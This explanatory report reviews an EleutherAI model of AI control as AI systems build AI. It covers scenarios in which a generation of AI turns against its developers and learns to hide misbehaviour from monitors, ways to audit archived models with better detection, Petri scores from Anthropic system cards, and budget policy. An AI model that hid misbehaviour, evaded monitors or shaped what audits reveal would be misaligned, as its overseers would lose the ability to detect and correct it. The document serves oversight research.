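Sudden failures are easier to see than gradual ones in EleutherAI's model. EleutherAI abruptly raised leakage to 0.9 to try to reproduce *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one new generation of AI turns against its developers. Observed misbehaviour jumped because the new systems needed time to learn to hide it. A gradual path to the same outcome produced no such jump, but it required assuming that monitors catch only 7% of misbehaviour today, which is well below the range EleutherAI considers plausible.

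### Auditing old models with new methods

To separate the two unknowns, EleutherAI proposes keeping old models and auditing them again as methods improve. Let $M(t')$ be the detection methods available at time $t'$, and $E(t)$ the difficulty of observing a model from time $t$. The later audit catches the fraction

$$O(t,t')=\frac{M(t')}{M(t')+E(t)} .$$

An old model can't develop new ways to evade detection, so $E(t)$ stays fixed while $M(t')$ grows. If the model misbehaves in 5% of tasks and the first audit catches half of these cases, that audit will find misbehavior in 2.5% of tasks. Later audits will find it in 3.3% after detection methods have doubled once, 4.0% after two doublings, and 4.7% after four. Once the results level off near 5%, the overseer knows the true rate and can work out that the first audit caught half of the cases.

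The weakness is the delay. EleutherAI assumes that AI labour doubles every five months. If detection methods keep pace, four doublings take 20 months, by which time AI labour is 16 times as large. EleutherAI suggests using older, better-understood models for AI development so that the results arrive in time to matter. Results can also level off because progress in auditing has stalled or because a capable adversary has controlled what the audits reveal. If newer audits raise more false alarms, the results may level off at too high a rate.

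EleutherAI cites early evidence from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models. The cards include scores from Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another in simulated scenarios and a separate model grades the tested model's behaviour. EleutherAI found that the same model's score for misaligned behaviour tended to rise from one card to the next, as the theory predicts. Two AI models read the scores off bar charts, with an error of 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 10.

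A rise in these scores is weak evidence that earlier audits missed anything. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which introduced 70 new scenarios, cautions that absolute scores depend on a largely arbitrary mix of scenarios. In February 2026, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 to run the scenarios for Claude Opus 4.6. By the time its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 appeared in June, Anthropic had replaced them with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and had also changed the scenarios and the grading models. A model that is better at running the scenarios can provoke misbehaviour that the tested model never showed in ordinary use, which would raise the score even if monitors had missed nothing.

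A cleaner test would have new graders reread stored records of an old model's real work. This is close to EleutherAI's own prediction that audits of an old model will level off if they use a representative sample of the tasks the model did at the time. The scores so far do not come from such a sample.

The model's fix rate comes from the same cards, but they support the comparison behind it better. EleutherAI compared successive models under the same audit and found that the part of the score above its minimum halved about every four months. It assumes in its model that this pace will continue. Since then, Anthropic has reported its best results yet on many measures for Claude Opus 5, but also a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour for Claude Mythos 5.1.

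### Choosing what to measure and choosing a policy

EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* defends using an explicit model. Some people argue that advanced AI will be better at defeating safeguards, others that it will help build better ones, and both claims are plausible. With a model, they have to state how large each effect is, and they can see whether their disagreement changes the outcome. EleutherAI points out that simple models have worked for epidemics and the climate.

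Researchers came to trust those models because they could compare them with many outbreaks and long temperature records. OpenAI could likewise check its forecasts of misbehaviour soon after each release. But nobody will be able to check the 25% for years, and a 5% change in one unmeasured input would overturn it. The post warns readers not to treat any one path as likely, but its threefold figure comes from the central path, and people could easily repeat that figure in a budget discussion without the warning.

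The verbal arguments are no more reliable, though. Someone who says safety needs "much more" money is also guessing about leakage and reproduction, and nobody can test those guesses until someone writes them down.

The model is more useful for deciding what to measure. In it, today's uncooperative share and the leakage from human work have no effect on the long-run result, and the share of intercepted work that developers discard has little effect. Leakage from AI work, the reproduction of uncooperative labour and the catch rate of monitors can each decide the outcome. A research funder can use this ranking even if every central estimate is wrong, as long as the model's structure is roughly right. If the structure is wrong, the ranking will leave something out. For example, the model has no input for how evasion responds to monitoring, so it can't show whether that is worth measuring.

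Choosing a budget is much harder, because the right choice depends on where the inputs fall within their range. An overseer could start with steps that are worthwhile for most input values. EleutherAI recommends archiving old models, along with the audit tools and records of the work the models did. Storage is cheap compared with tripling the safety budget, and without it nobody can repeat the old audits later. EleutherAI also recommends that companies and governments prepare to respond quickly to signs of rising risk, and considers this advice less dependent on the exact inputs than the threefold figure. In the simulated futures, acting on a rise in observed misbehaviour when AI labour equals human labour would have been unnecessary 29% of the time, so an easily reversed first response would suit that signal better than a permanent one.
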